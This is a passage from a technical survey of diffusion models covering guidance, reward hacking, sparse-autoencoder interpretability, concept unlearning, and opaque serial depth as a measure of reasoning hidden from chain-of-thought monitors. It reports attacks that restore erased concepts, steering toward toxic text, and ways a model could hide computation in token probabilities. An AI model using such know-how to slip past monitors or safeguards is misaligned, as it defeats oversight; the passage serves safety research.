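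Whether the sampler can repair such drafts depends on the type of noise. Schiff and colleagues argue that plain masked diffusion is harder to guide because it can't revise a token after filling it in. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, consider guidance especially effective with random-token noise or remasking. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) cautions that theoretical understanding of how guidance behaves with discrete data is still limited.

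### Continuous text models, from Diffusion-LM to Sigma

Gradients can steer a text model that denoises embeddings, as they do image models. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach. At each step, the sampler adjusts the embeddings to raise both the fluency of the text and a classifier's score. The paper tested six controls, including a sentence's content, parse tree and length. On the tasks that used a classifier, Diffusion-LM succeeded almost twice as often as earlier methods for steering a frozen language model, and it matched or beat models fine-tuned for each task. But it was slower than an autoregressive model and worse at predicting text.

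Sigma, the large continuous model from October 2026, combines two adjustments. The first is classifier-free guidance, with a second prediction that ignores all the preceding text. The second, score temperature, moves the predicted clean vector ê further from the current draft:

zₜ/αₜ + (1/τ) · (ê − zₜ/αₜ)

With τ = 0.1, the prediction moves ten times as far from the rescaled draft. Yang and colleagues found that the two adjustments worked better together than separately, and better when applied to the embeddings than to the token probabilities. Guidance needed no special training, because many training sequences began mid-document and the first block had no context. For a single user, making both predictions in one pass added less than 5 percent to the running time.

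With both adjustments, Sigma-8B averaged 71.2 on six mathematics and coding tests. NVIDIA's masked model of the same size averaged 70.2, and 69.7 when it generated token by token. Sigma needed 256 denoising steps per block of 32 tokens to reach 71.2, or about eight network passes per token. With 32 steps per block, it averaged 70.2. The faster version, which Yang and colleagues trained to denoise in a few steps, needs neither adjustment, so the benefit of guidance can be trained into the weights. These experiments only tested steering Sigma towards its own context, not control over properties such as tone or toxicity.

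Guidance can also push predictions away from those of a weaker model, even without a prompt. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the weaker prediction from a small network attached to an early layer of the main one. Running a second model instead would take 1.4 to 2 times as much computation. For a continuous text model called ELF-L, the method reduced perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model, from 38 to 23.

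Dilip and colleagues compared the outputs at equal entropy, a rough measure of variety. This matters because a diffusion model can appear better just by giving up diversity for quality, as Dieleman warns in *Continuous diffusion language models*. But equal entropy doesn't rule out other ways of lowering perplexity without improving the text, and one of the guided samples refers to "more wealthy low-income families".

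### Running several drafts at once

Many rewards give only a score, with no usable gradient. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Sequential Monte Carlo makes the selection during generation. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version Feynman-Kac steering:

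1. Start k drafts from separate noise.
2. At a few chosen steps, predict the finished output of each draft and score it.
3. Draw k drafts from the current set, with repetition allowed, in proportion to exp(λ × the rise in score since the last check).
4. Continue denoising. Fresh noise makes the copies diverge.

If four drafts have gained 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 since the last check and λ is 10, the first fills an average of 2.8 of the four places, the second fills about one, and the other two are usually dropped. The factors from all the checks multiply to exp(λr) for the finished output, so with enough drafts the outputs follow p\*, the target of reward training with a KL penalty of β = 1/λ.

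Singhal and colleagues steered four image models with ImageReward and measured accuracy on GenEval, in percent.

| | One image | Best of four | Feynman-Kac, four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 54.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.8 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.0 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| SDXL | 55.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing among four images, which works just as well with an autoregressive generator. Selecting during denoising adds at most 2.2 points. With version 1.5, four drafts took 8.1 seconds and a single image took 2.4. Guidance with ImageReward's gradient took 20 seconds and reached only 45 percent.

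Selection during generation helps much more when the desired property is rare. To test control and find dangerous behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered a small masked text model towards toxic language, which it produced 0.3 percent of the time without steering. Best-of-eight can make any text at most eight times as likely, and it raised the rate to 3.7 percent. That slightly exceeds eight times 0.3, presumably because so few of the original texts were toxic. Feynman-Kac steering can multiply the probability at every check, and it reached 53 percent with eight drafts. Averaging the score over more predictions per draft raised this to 65 percent.

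Plain sequential Monte Carlo proposes new drafts without using the reward. If none of them is good, the set fills with copies of a few mediocre ones. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) describes nested methods that try several continuations of each draft before choosing one. In a test that rewarded toxic text, nested methods with four drafts and eight continuations of each reached a toxicity rate of 39 to 40 percent, compared with 25 percent for the plain method on the same model. The nested methods score eight times as many candidates per step, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. All the methods weakened on longer texts. With eight drafts, the plain method fell from 57 percent at 50 tokens to 29 percent at 300. One nested method fell from 70 to 30 percent, which removed nearly all of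 its lead, and the other fell from 68 to 47 percent.

*Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman-Kac steering* (2025) notes that the computation these methods require grows in proportion to the number of drafts and reward evaluations. It also shows the usual trade-off when steering protein designs, where a higher λ makes selection stricter but reduces variety.

Sequential Monte Carlo also works with autoregressive models, but the reward has to apply to unfinished text. Singhal and colleagues cite two solutions: using only rewards that depend on a short stretch ahead, or training a model to predict the final score. Diffusion models can use an ordinary reward model from the start, though a trained predictor helps them too. In another text diffusion model, a trained predictor raised the toxicity rate from 25 to 39 percent with eight drafts.

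### Filling gaps around fixed text

When a constraint requires particular words in particular places, a developer can put those words on the canvas, restore them after every denoising step, and let the network fill the gaps to fit the text on both sides. This needs no classifier and guarantees that the words appear, whereas guidance only makes a property more likely. It also gives users a way to set the opening words of a harmful answer.

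When filling a gap, a standard autoregressive model cannot take into account the text that follows, but developers can train one to do so. Li and colleagues found that Diffusion-LM, without special training for the task, filled gaps much better than steered autoregressive models and about as well as an autoregressive model trained from scratch to do it.

In infilling, the number of free positions sets the length of the gap. This helps control length but is a problem when the right length is unknown. Kuleshov and colleagues mention newer models, such as Edit Flows, that can insert and delete tokens. With random-token noise, the network's input doesn't show which words are fixed, so the network may at first treat them as noise. In DiffusionGemma, words fixed in a later canvas can't influence the current one unless they are also in the prompt.

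### Is diffusion more controllable?

The best evidence that diffusion models are easier to steer than autoregressive models comes from data other than ordinary text. Schiff and colleagues generated DNA, molecules and images made of discrete tokens. Their guided diffusion models met the target conditions better than autoregressive models did, including those steered with FUDGE or with PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations. Kuleshov and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, report that diffusion achieves more of the desired property at a similar level of naturalness. Molecules and DNA suit diffusion well because they have small vocabularies and less of a natural left-to-right order, and because the target is usually a property of the whole sequence.

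For ordinary text, the comparisons are older and weaker. Li and colleagues compared Diffusion-LM with frozen autoregressive models that predate chatbots able to follow users' requests. Singhal and colleagues used GPT-2, without steering, as their autoregressive baseline. They steered a diffusion model of the same size towards text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability, and its output had a lower perplexity than GPT-2's (11.0 compared with 14.1). But a grammar classifier accepted 80 percent of the diffusion model's output and 88 percent of GPT-2's.

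IFEval is closer to everyday use. It gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Yang and colleagues report scores for three 3-billion-parameter models that can each generate both ways with the same weights.

| | Denoising | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Diffusion | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Sigma | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Sigma, earlier version | 70.1 | 73.6 |

Neither diffusion nor autoregressive generation is consistently more controllable. Diffusion's advantage is best supported for fixed text, rare attributes and properties of a whole sequence, when it is compared with an autoregressive model that wasn't trained for the task. There is little evidence of an advantage where a prompt is enough.

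### Reward hacking without training

Guidance can exploit a flawed reward as readily as training can. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) guided the image generator FLUX.1 with a reward for brightness inside a circle at the top right and darkness elsewhere. Guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder shown in the original image. A reward for blueness produced a flat blue picture without the artist or the candles in the prompt. Guidance with ImageReward produced a dramatic picture of a miner, but without the split between above and below ground specified in the prompt.

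The usual way of computing the guidance makes this worse. To reach p\*, the sampler should follow the gradient of

log E[ exp(λr(x)) | zₜ ]

where the average covers every clean image x that the draft could still become. Most implementations estimate it from one such image or a few. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the effect for normally distributed data with variance s² and the reward −(x − a)². When λs² = 1, exact guidance moves the mean two-thirds of the way to the best value, a, and leaves a third of the variance. Guidance based on one image moves the mean 108 percent of the way and leaves 14 percent of the variance. It therefore overshoots even when the reward has no flaws.

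Using k images changes the result by at most a multiple of √(log k), so extra images help only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead reduce λ while the final image is still uncertain:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λvₜ)

where vₜ is the variance of the clean images that the draft could become. On FLUX.1, this limited reward hacking at least as well as using eight images per step, with an eighth of the computation, and it kept the welder and the artist in the picture. The formula is exact only for simple normal distributions, so developers have to tune the assumed variance for real images.

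Weaker guidance doesn't help when the starting noise leads to the wrong kind of image. If half of all seeds lead to the good kind and the reward has no gradient pointing from one kind to the other, guided runs still end in the good kind only half the time. Best-of-n raises this to 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 94 percent with four runs. Some methods optimize the starting noise and try to prevent reward hacking by keeping it close to the original. *MIRA* points out that this is not enough, because similar noise can produce very different images.

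Methods that only select drafts can also exploit a flawed scorer. Singhal and colleagues' toxicity test used one classifier for steering and a second only for checking the results. Before steering, the first flagged 0.3 percent of texts and the second flagged 1.9 percent. Under the strongest steering, the first flagged 65 percent and the second 52 percent. Some of the apparent gain was therefore probably specific to the steering classifier. Autoregressive models have the same weakness whenever a scorer chooses among their outputs. Denoising gives the scorer more chances to influence the output, and in continuous models the scorer's gradient can also change the draft directly.

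## Features inside the network and how they change across steps

Researchers can also study the network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its predictions. In an autoregressive model, each activation belongs to a token position and a layer. The network computes it once, and later tokens can't change it.

A diffusion network uses the same weights at every noise level and recomputes every position at each step, so identifying an activation requires its step as well as its layer and position. When DiffusionGemma takes 12 steps to fill a canvas, each layer produces 12 activations for every position. Researchers therefore have to choose which steps to study and at which steps to intervene, and check whether an activation pattern means the same thing in heavy noise as in a nearly finished output.

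### Training a sparse autoencoder on denoising steps

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to h, which strengthens the feature.

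*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained a single SAE on all 50 denoising steps of a version of Stable Diffusion. At each step, the layer studied produces a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, so one image supplies 12,800 training examples. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) instead trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising. Separate SAEs can fit each stage more closely, but they make it harder to follow one feature through the steps than a shared SAE does, because feature 37 in one has no particular relation to feature 37 in another.

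The largest image model here is FLUX.1, with 12 billion parameters. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary SAE training on this model left more than 99 percent of the features permanently inactive, because a few directions contained most of the variation in the activations. Rescaling the activations to even out this variation reduced the inactive share to less than 30 percent.

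In the interpretability test, a vision-language model described what activated each feature and then judged which other images fitted the description. By this test, SAE features were easier to interpret than single neurons, and many stood for concrete things such as hats and faces. The SAEs were trained only on single-step generation from pure noise, so these results don't show how FLUX.1's features change during denoising.

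### Layout first, then style, then texture

Tinaz and colleagues tracked how features change across steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled each feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active, then used the labels to predict where objects would be in the finished image. The predictions were surprisingly good even with activations from the first step, when the network's predicted clean image still showed nothing recognizable.

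One experiment tested whether the features affect the image by trying to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. It added the object's feature directions there and subtracted them everywhere else. This worked early in denoising. By the middle steps the layout was fixed, but changing a style feature could still alter the style. In the last steps, interventions changed only small texture details.

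The early layout signal is further evidence that reward methods give too little weight to the early steps when they score those steps only by the predicted image. A safety monitor that checks only the predicted image could have the same problem, and using the activations might let it detect some content sooner.

Features from early denoising steps are less precise, however. Cywiński and Deja tried to identify the object in an image from SAE features, using activations from when the network ran without the prompt so that the prompt couldn't reveal the object. Accuracy improved as denoising progressed, and about two well-chosen features per object were enough for high accuracy at most steps.

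### Removing a concept with SAeUron

SAeUron uses these features to stop a model from generating a chosen object or style. It first gives each feature a score at each denoising step:

score = (share of total activation on images with the concept) − (share on images without it)

A feature that accounts for 3 percent of the activation on horse images and 0.2 percent on others scores 0.028. Most features score close to zero. During generation, SAeUron finds the places where a high-scoring feature is more active than its average and replaces its value f with γμf, where μ is its average on images with the concept and γ is negative. With γ = −1, μ = 1.5 and f = 2, the new value is −3. The decoder turns the edited features back into an activation, and the network continues from there. SAeUron repeats this at every step.

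The usual test is UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. An object counts as removed if a classifier no longer recognizes it in images whose prompts ask for it. The table compares SAeUron with three methods that change the generator's weights:

- ESD trains the model to treat a prompt naming the concept as if there were no prompt.
- UCE uses a formula to rewrite the weights through which the prompt affects the image.
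- SalUn retrains only the weights most involved in producing the concept.

It also includes two newer methods, SAEParate and CGRU, described below. All figures are percentages.

| | Changes the generator's weights | Target object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Yes | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | Yes | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | Yes | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
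| SAeUron | No | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| SAEParate | No | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 |
| CGRU | Yes | 95.4 | 81.6 | Not reported |

SAeUron does better with styles, removing about 96 percent while keeping 99 percent of other styles and of objects. Its results for objects vary between versions of the paper. In the first version, it removed 84 percent of objects and kept 90 percent of other objects and 77 percent of styles. The versions with higher removal keep less, so the differences may reflect how strongly the researchers suppressed the features.

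Collateral damage is much worse when the target is a combination, such as dogs in cartoon style. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, found that SAeUron removed 63 percent of such targets but kept only 17 percent of other objects in the same style. They attribute the damage to features shared between related concepts. Their method, SAEParate, uses concept labels during SAE training to push the activation patterns of different concepts apart. It removed 94 percent of the combinations and kept 93 percent of other objects in the same style. Because SAEParate needs these labels, developers must know in advance which distinctions will matter.

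### Damage that the benchmark misses

When a classifier no longer detects a horse in an image, the edit may have removed the horse cleanly or ruined the picture. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to look for visible artifacts and found them in 57 percent of SAeUron's images, compared with 2 percent of images from the unedited model. This automatic check may be too lenient, since on a sample of images from SAEmnesia, a related method, people found artifacts in 91 percent and the vision-language model in 40 percent.

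The likely cause is the negative feature values. Features are normally zero or positive, so a value of −3 produces activations unlike those the later layers received in training. At a typical suppression strength, 28 percent of SAeUron's activation values fell outside the original range.

Cassano and colleagues therefore use the SAE only to find the parts of an image that contain the object, then replace the activations there with others from the same image and step. This lowered SAeUron's artifact rate from 57 to 16 percent, while object removal fell only from 87 to 85 percent. An SAE can evidently detect a concept well even if it is poor at editing it. The paper cites studies of autoregressive language models that reached a similar conclusion, so the weakness doesn't come from denoising alone.

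Repeating the edit at every step may add to the damage. In Shabalin and colleagues' tests on FLUX.1, steering at all seven steps caused noticeable artifacts, so they steered only at the first five. Their steering also needed a suitable prompt. For example, an anime feature changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person".

### Removal by reinforcement learning

Developers can also train the generator to avoid a concept, without first finding any features. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, use the denoising MDP with a reward that rises as a classifier becomes less confident that the concept is present. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from each partly denoised image. The advantage at a step is

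A = final reward − critic's prediction

If the critic predicts a reward of 4 and the image receives a reward of 7, the step gets an advantage of 3 instead of 7. Subtracting the prediction makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The method, CGRU, takes two to five hours of training per object on one H100 processor.

CGRU has the highest removal rate in the table, but it also removes nearly a fifth of the other objects. It is trained only on prompts for the unwanted concept, so its reward doesn't directly encourage keeping other objects. Its images usually replace the missing object with something plausible, such as another object or a person. Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to avoid generating the concept while still representing it internally. It could also learn to exploit the classifier's errors, a form of reward hacking,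 although the benchmark uses a different classifier from the one in training.

On prompts that tend to produce nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 743 detectable exposed body parts. SAeUron reduced the count to 18, and CGRU reduced it to 40.

### Whether removed concepts return

An attacker can search for words that bring back a removed concept. Cywiński and Deja reported that SAeUron's removal rate barely fell under UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimizes five extra tokens at the start of the prompt. Cassano and colleagues repeated the attack with the same number of tokens and rounds, and SAeUron's object removal rate fell from 84 to 34 percent. Their own replacement method ended slightly lower, at 28 percent. The papers don't explain the disagreement, but the later result makes it unsafe to assume that SAeUron resists such attacks.

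In the nudity tests, the same attack raised the success rate from 0 to 10 percent against CGRU and from 20 to 76 percent against ESD.

Removed concepts can also return by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) removed concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven weight-editing methods, then fine-tuned the models on other images of the same type. For example, after removing 100 celebrities, they trained on images of other celebrities. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the removed concept, for five of the methods.

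| | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | After | Objects, before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

UCE held up well here, but its protection seems to last only if nobody tries to undo it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used light fine-tuning designed to bring erased concepts back, and those removed by ESD and UCE both returned in high quality. UCE was also poor at removing violence, hate and similar content, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found unsafe content in 65 percent of its images even before fine-tuning.

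In a simplified linear diffusion model, some of what had been removed inevitably returned whenever the fine-tuning updates overlapped with the directions that removal had suppressed. The effect was strongest at early, noisy steps.

These experiments don't cover SAE-based removal methods such as SAeUron. SAeUron leaves the generator's weights intact, so anyone who can switch off the SAE gets the concept back at once. Being able to undo the removal is convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but the method offers little protection once the weights are public.

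### DLM-Scope and the features of text models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two masked diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. For each diffusion model, they trained one set of SAEs on masked positions and another on unmasked ones. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, and each set covered six layers.

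The faithfulness test replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted tokens. With enough active features, the change was small in most layers, though deep layers needed more features than early ones. In some early layers, a very sparse SAE improved the diffusion models' predictions, an effect that was weak or absent in the autoregressive models. This improvement is not quite a sign of faithfulness, since a perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged.

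The features vary in how well they can be described. A language model's description of a feature for the Internet of Things correctly predicted its activity in 93 percent of test passages. For a feature described as responding to the letter "e", the figure was only 29 percent.

To see how features shift during denoising, the study compared the most active features at each position in consecutive steps. Overlap is the number of features shared by both steps divided by the number that appear in either. If features A, B, C and D become A, B, C and E, the overlap is 3/5. The study ran Dream on 800 grade-school arithmetic problems, filling in one token per step in three orders.

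When Dream filled in tokens in a random order, its features changed little from step to step, and it solved 8 percent of the problems. With two orders that start from the most confident predictions, it solved 56 and 59 percent, and the features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled. Deep-layer features kept changing even after the model had filled in the token. Three orders are too few to show that these changes help the model reason, but the changes do matter for monitoring. A token's features stay fixed once computed in an autoregressive model, but in Dream, a monitor that reads them only when the token appears can miss what the network later represents at that position.

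### Does steering work better in diffusion models?

Wang and colleagues also report that steering with SAE features often works better in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones. They started texts with neutral phrases such as "I once heard that", added a feature's direction to the activations, and measured how much more the text expressed the feature's concept. The overall score is this gain plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, so less fluent text lowers it. The table compares Qwen with Dream, using the SAEs trained on masked positions.

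| Layer | Qwen, concept gain | Qwen, overall score | Dream, concept gain | Dream, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Dream has the higher overall score in five of the six layers, but in the first four its concept gain is no larger than Qwen's. Its advantage in the early layers comes from losing less fluency. In the two deepest layers, steering also expresses the concept more strongly in Dream than in Qwen. A developer would choose the best layer for each model, where the concept gain is 0.28 for Qwen and 0.35 for Dream.

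The amount of intervention also differed between the models. In Dream, the researchers added the direction at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, so the network could repeatedly adjust the whole text to fit the concept. Qwen had only one pass per token. Denoising may well explain Dream's better fluency, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the extra intervention.

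SAEs trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version, except in layer 27. Steering is especially effective in that layer, so developers would probably need to retrain its SAE after fine-tuning.

### Reusing Gemma 4's tools on DiffusionGemma

In August 2026, researchers tested whether three kinds of tools built for Gemma 4 still work on DiffusionGemma, its converted version.

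A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations. Probes trained on Gemma 4 for 56 concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait, largely kept their accuracy on DiffusionGemma. Most were trained on up to 1,024 examples each. New probes trained on DiffusionGemma did slightly better when each position could attend to the text on both sides, though DiffusionGemma's additional training could also explain the improvement.

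The researchers built steering vectors for 11 concepts, including happiness, by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. They added or subtracted each vector while the model continued a neutral prompt, and a blinded judge had to pick the output with the vector added. Vectors from Gemma 4 mostly worked on DiffusionGemma too. The researchers added the vectors at prompt positions, so the result is weaker evidence about steering the noisy canvas directly.

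The Jacobian lens translates an activation h from a middle layer into words. It multiplies h by J, the average effect of a small change in that layer on the final layer, and then applies the model's output matrix U:

word scores = U · J · h

The test measured how often an expected intermediate word, such as a rhyme needed in the next line of a poem, ranked among the top 20. Lenses largely transferred between the models. In DiffusionGemma, they sometimes revealed a number before the position where it appears in the text, because the network can look ahead within the canvas. A monitor may therefore find a concept at a different position from the words that express it.

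Conversion is a favourable case for reusing these tools, because the converted model starts with the original's weights and there is little reason for training to move a useful concept to a new direction. Two networks trained separately could represent the same concept in unrelated directions, and a probe for one would then be useless on the other. Even with conversion, the two models' activations were considerably less similar in deeper layers, partly because of the additional training and partly the two-way attention.

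LLaDA-8B is a harder test for SAEs than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream's developers started from Qwen, an autoregressive model. DLM-Scope found usable features in both. In the second-deepest layer tested, steering LLaDA scored up to 0.20, compared with 0.04 for LLaMA. Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 also have interpretable features, and neither was converted from an autoregressive model. SAEs therefore don't depend on conversion, but researchers had to train new ones for each of these models. A diffusion model trained from scratch would also need its own probes and steering vectors, so developers couldn't count on safety tools built for an existing autoregressive model.

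## Hidden computation between denoising steps

An autoregressive language model can do only a limited amount of reasoning before it produces the next token. For harder problems it writes reasoning text before the answer, called a chain of thought, which people or other models can check for signs of misbehaviour. A diffusion model may pass vectors from one denoising step to the next, so it could carry out a long calculation whose intermediate results never appear as text.

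In an autoregressive model, each layer can use vectors that lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Information can move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, but it can return from the last layer to the first only as a generated token. So a calculation that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows has to go through the text. Self-conditioning removes this restriction by feeding the predictions from the end of one pass, as vectors, into the start of the next.

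### Measuring how much can stay hidden

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring this capacity by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through a state that people can read. They calculate it by treating the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path, so operations that can run at the same time don't add depth. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then combine the results. Adding 256 numbers has a depth of eight.

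Many circuits can compute the same function f, so its depth is

depth(f) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f

The size of the circuit may grow only polynomially with the number of the network's parameters. Without this limit, a gigantic table of ready-made answers would make every function look shallow. The next step is to mark every state that people can read, including the prompt and the output. Each readable state u is a function f_u of the readable states before it, and

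opaque serial depth = the largest depth(f_u) over all readable states u

For example, a network might have one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, so its depth is 2. The second also adds four numbers, which takes two more steps, so its depth is 4. The output layer multiplies and adds, so its depth is 3. If people can read only the input and the output, the opaque serial depth is at most 9. If they can also read the values after the first hidden layer, this bound falls to 7, the depth of the longest stretch they still can't read.

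Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds based on the network's actual operations. For Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model from Google, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's limit of about 32,000 tokens, the bound is about 4,490. Doubling the context adds only 8, but feeding the final vectors back in for a second pass would roughly double the bound.

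Opaque serial depth measures how many consecutive hidden operations an architecture permits, not how many a trained model uses. A model with low opaque serial depth can still do a lot of hidden work in parallel.

### Which states count as readable

The result depends heavily on which states count as readable, and "readable" has no agreed technical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. The first is whether an observer who sees only the state can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The second is how the state got its meaning in training. Learning to imitate human text gives tokens roughly the meaning they have for people, but other training goals, such as a reward for correct answers, can change that meaning.

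On the second test, Brown-Cohen and colleagues rate the intermediate drafts of text diffusion models as readable, and more so than the chains of thought of models trained with rewards. They argue this because diffusion training typically applies a single step to a noisy text and compares the result directly with the original. The argument fails if training runs several steps before the comparison, because the model then also learns to produce whatever in the early steps helps the later ones.

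Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, applies a stricter standard. A state counts as readable only if it consists of tokens that the model first learned to use by imitating text or other media people can understand. Developers must not have changed the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data, and training must not send gradients back through the state. Ordinary reward training doesn't disqualify a state, even if it makes the text hard to follow. Redwood accepts this weakness because it wants a standard companies can apply to a design before training the model.

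| State the model passes on | Readable for Brown-Cohen and colleagues? | Readable for Redwood? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought after reward training | Probably, unless the reward training is very heavy | Yes |
| Drafts made only of tokens, as in LLaDA and Dream | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy embeddings, as in continuous text diffusion | Yes, with single-step training | No |
| Weighted mixtures of token embeddings | Yes, if the training is otherwise unchanged | No |
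| Vectors trained only to help solve the task | Probably not | No |

LLaDA and Dream have a low opaque serial depth under both standards, so denoising alone doesn't create a long hidden path. Passing vectors between steps does, and autoregressive models can do this too. COCONUT, an experimental method for autoregressive models, feeds the network's final activations back into its first layer in place of tokens, so the hidden path grows with every reasoning step.

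Redwood still suspects that diffusion models with token-only drafts will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, especially after heavy reward training. It also discusses limiting how much text a model may produce per pass. Its rough guide is that a sentence seems fine and 10,000 tokens seem concerning. DiffusionGemma's 256 tokens fall in between.

### DiffusionGemma's depth

DiffusionGemma passes on mixtures of token embeddings, the case on which the two standards disagree. After step t, it computes

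Sᵗ = softmax(ℓᵗ / τₜ) · W_E

Here ℓᵗ contains the network's raw scores for every vocabulary entry at every position, τₜ is the temperature, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. W_E is the table of token embeddings, so each row of Sᵗ is the average embedding for one position, weighted by probability. If "sunset" and "moon" each have a probability of 0.5, the row lies halfway between their embeddings. In the next step, a small extra network with 7.8 million parameters processes Sᵗ, and the model adds the result to the embeddings of the tokens on the canvas.

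A row can hold much more than two candidates. A model could in principle store intermediate results in tiny differences between the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens, where nobody reading the draft would notice them.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the opaque serial depth for a context of 256,000 tokens, with and without the assumption that the states between steps are readable.

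| | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, from which Google built DiffusionGemma | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The longest hidden path covers one denoising step if the states are readable, and all the steps of a canvas if they aren't. The last row assumes 48 steps, the maximum in the recommended settings, but Google says 12 to 16 is typical. Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third of the worst case. Interpolating between the bounds for 1 and 48 steps gives a depth of about 160,000 to 210,000 for 12 to 16 steps, or roughly eight to ten times Gemma 4's depth.

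A longer answer barely changes these figures, because DiffusionGemma resets the self-conditioning vectors to zero when it starts a new canvas and carries over only the finished tokens from the previous one. An answer of 16 canvases therefore has 16 separate hidden paths, with readable text between them.

The ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers. The tool gives the larger Gemma 4 31B a bound of only 13,750. Gemma 4 26B and DiffusionGemma send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, and the tool counts the sorting this requires, although the sorting only makes the computation more efficient.

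### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

To test whether the lower figure is justified, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from Sᵗ and checked whether the model still performed as well. At every position and step, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose four tokens at a position have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.02, and thousands of others share the last 0.03. A cutoff of 3 percent leaves the first three probabilities unchanged and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over all the other tokens. The next step then receives no information about which of the unlikely tokens were more probable.

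The researchers tested the modified model on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with written reasoning switched on. It matched the original scores when it kept only the top eight tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability above 3 percent. Stricter cuts lowered the scores. So the model doesn't need a code hidden among unlikely tokens for these tasks. The test can't rule out a code in the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, where 0.61 might mean something different from 0.62.

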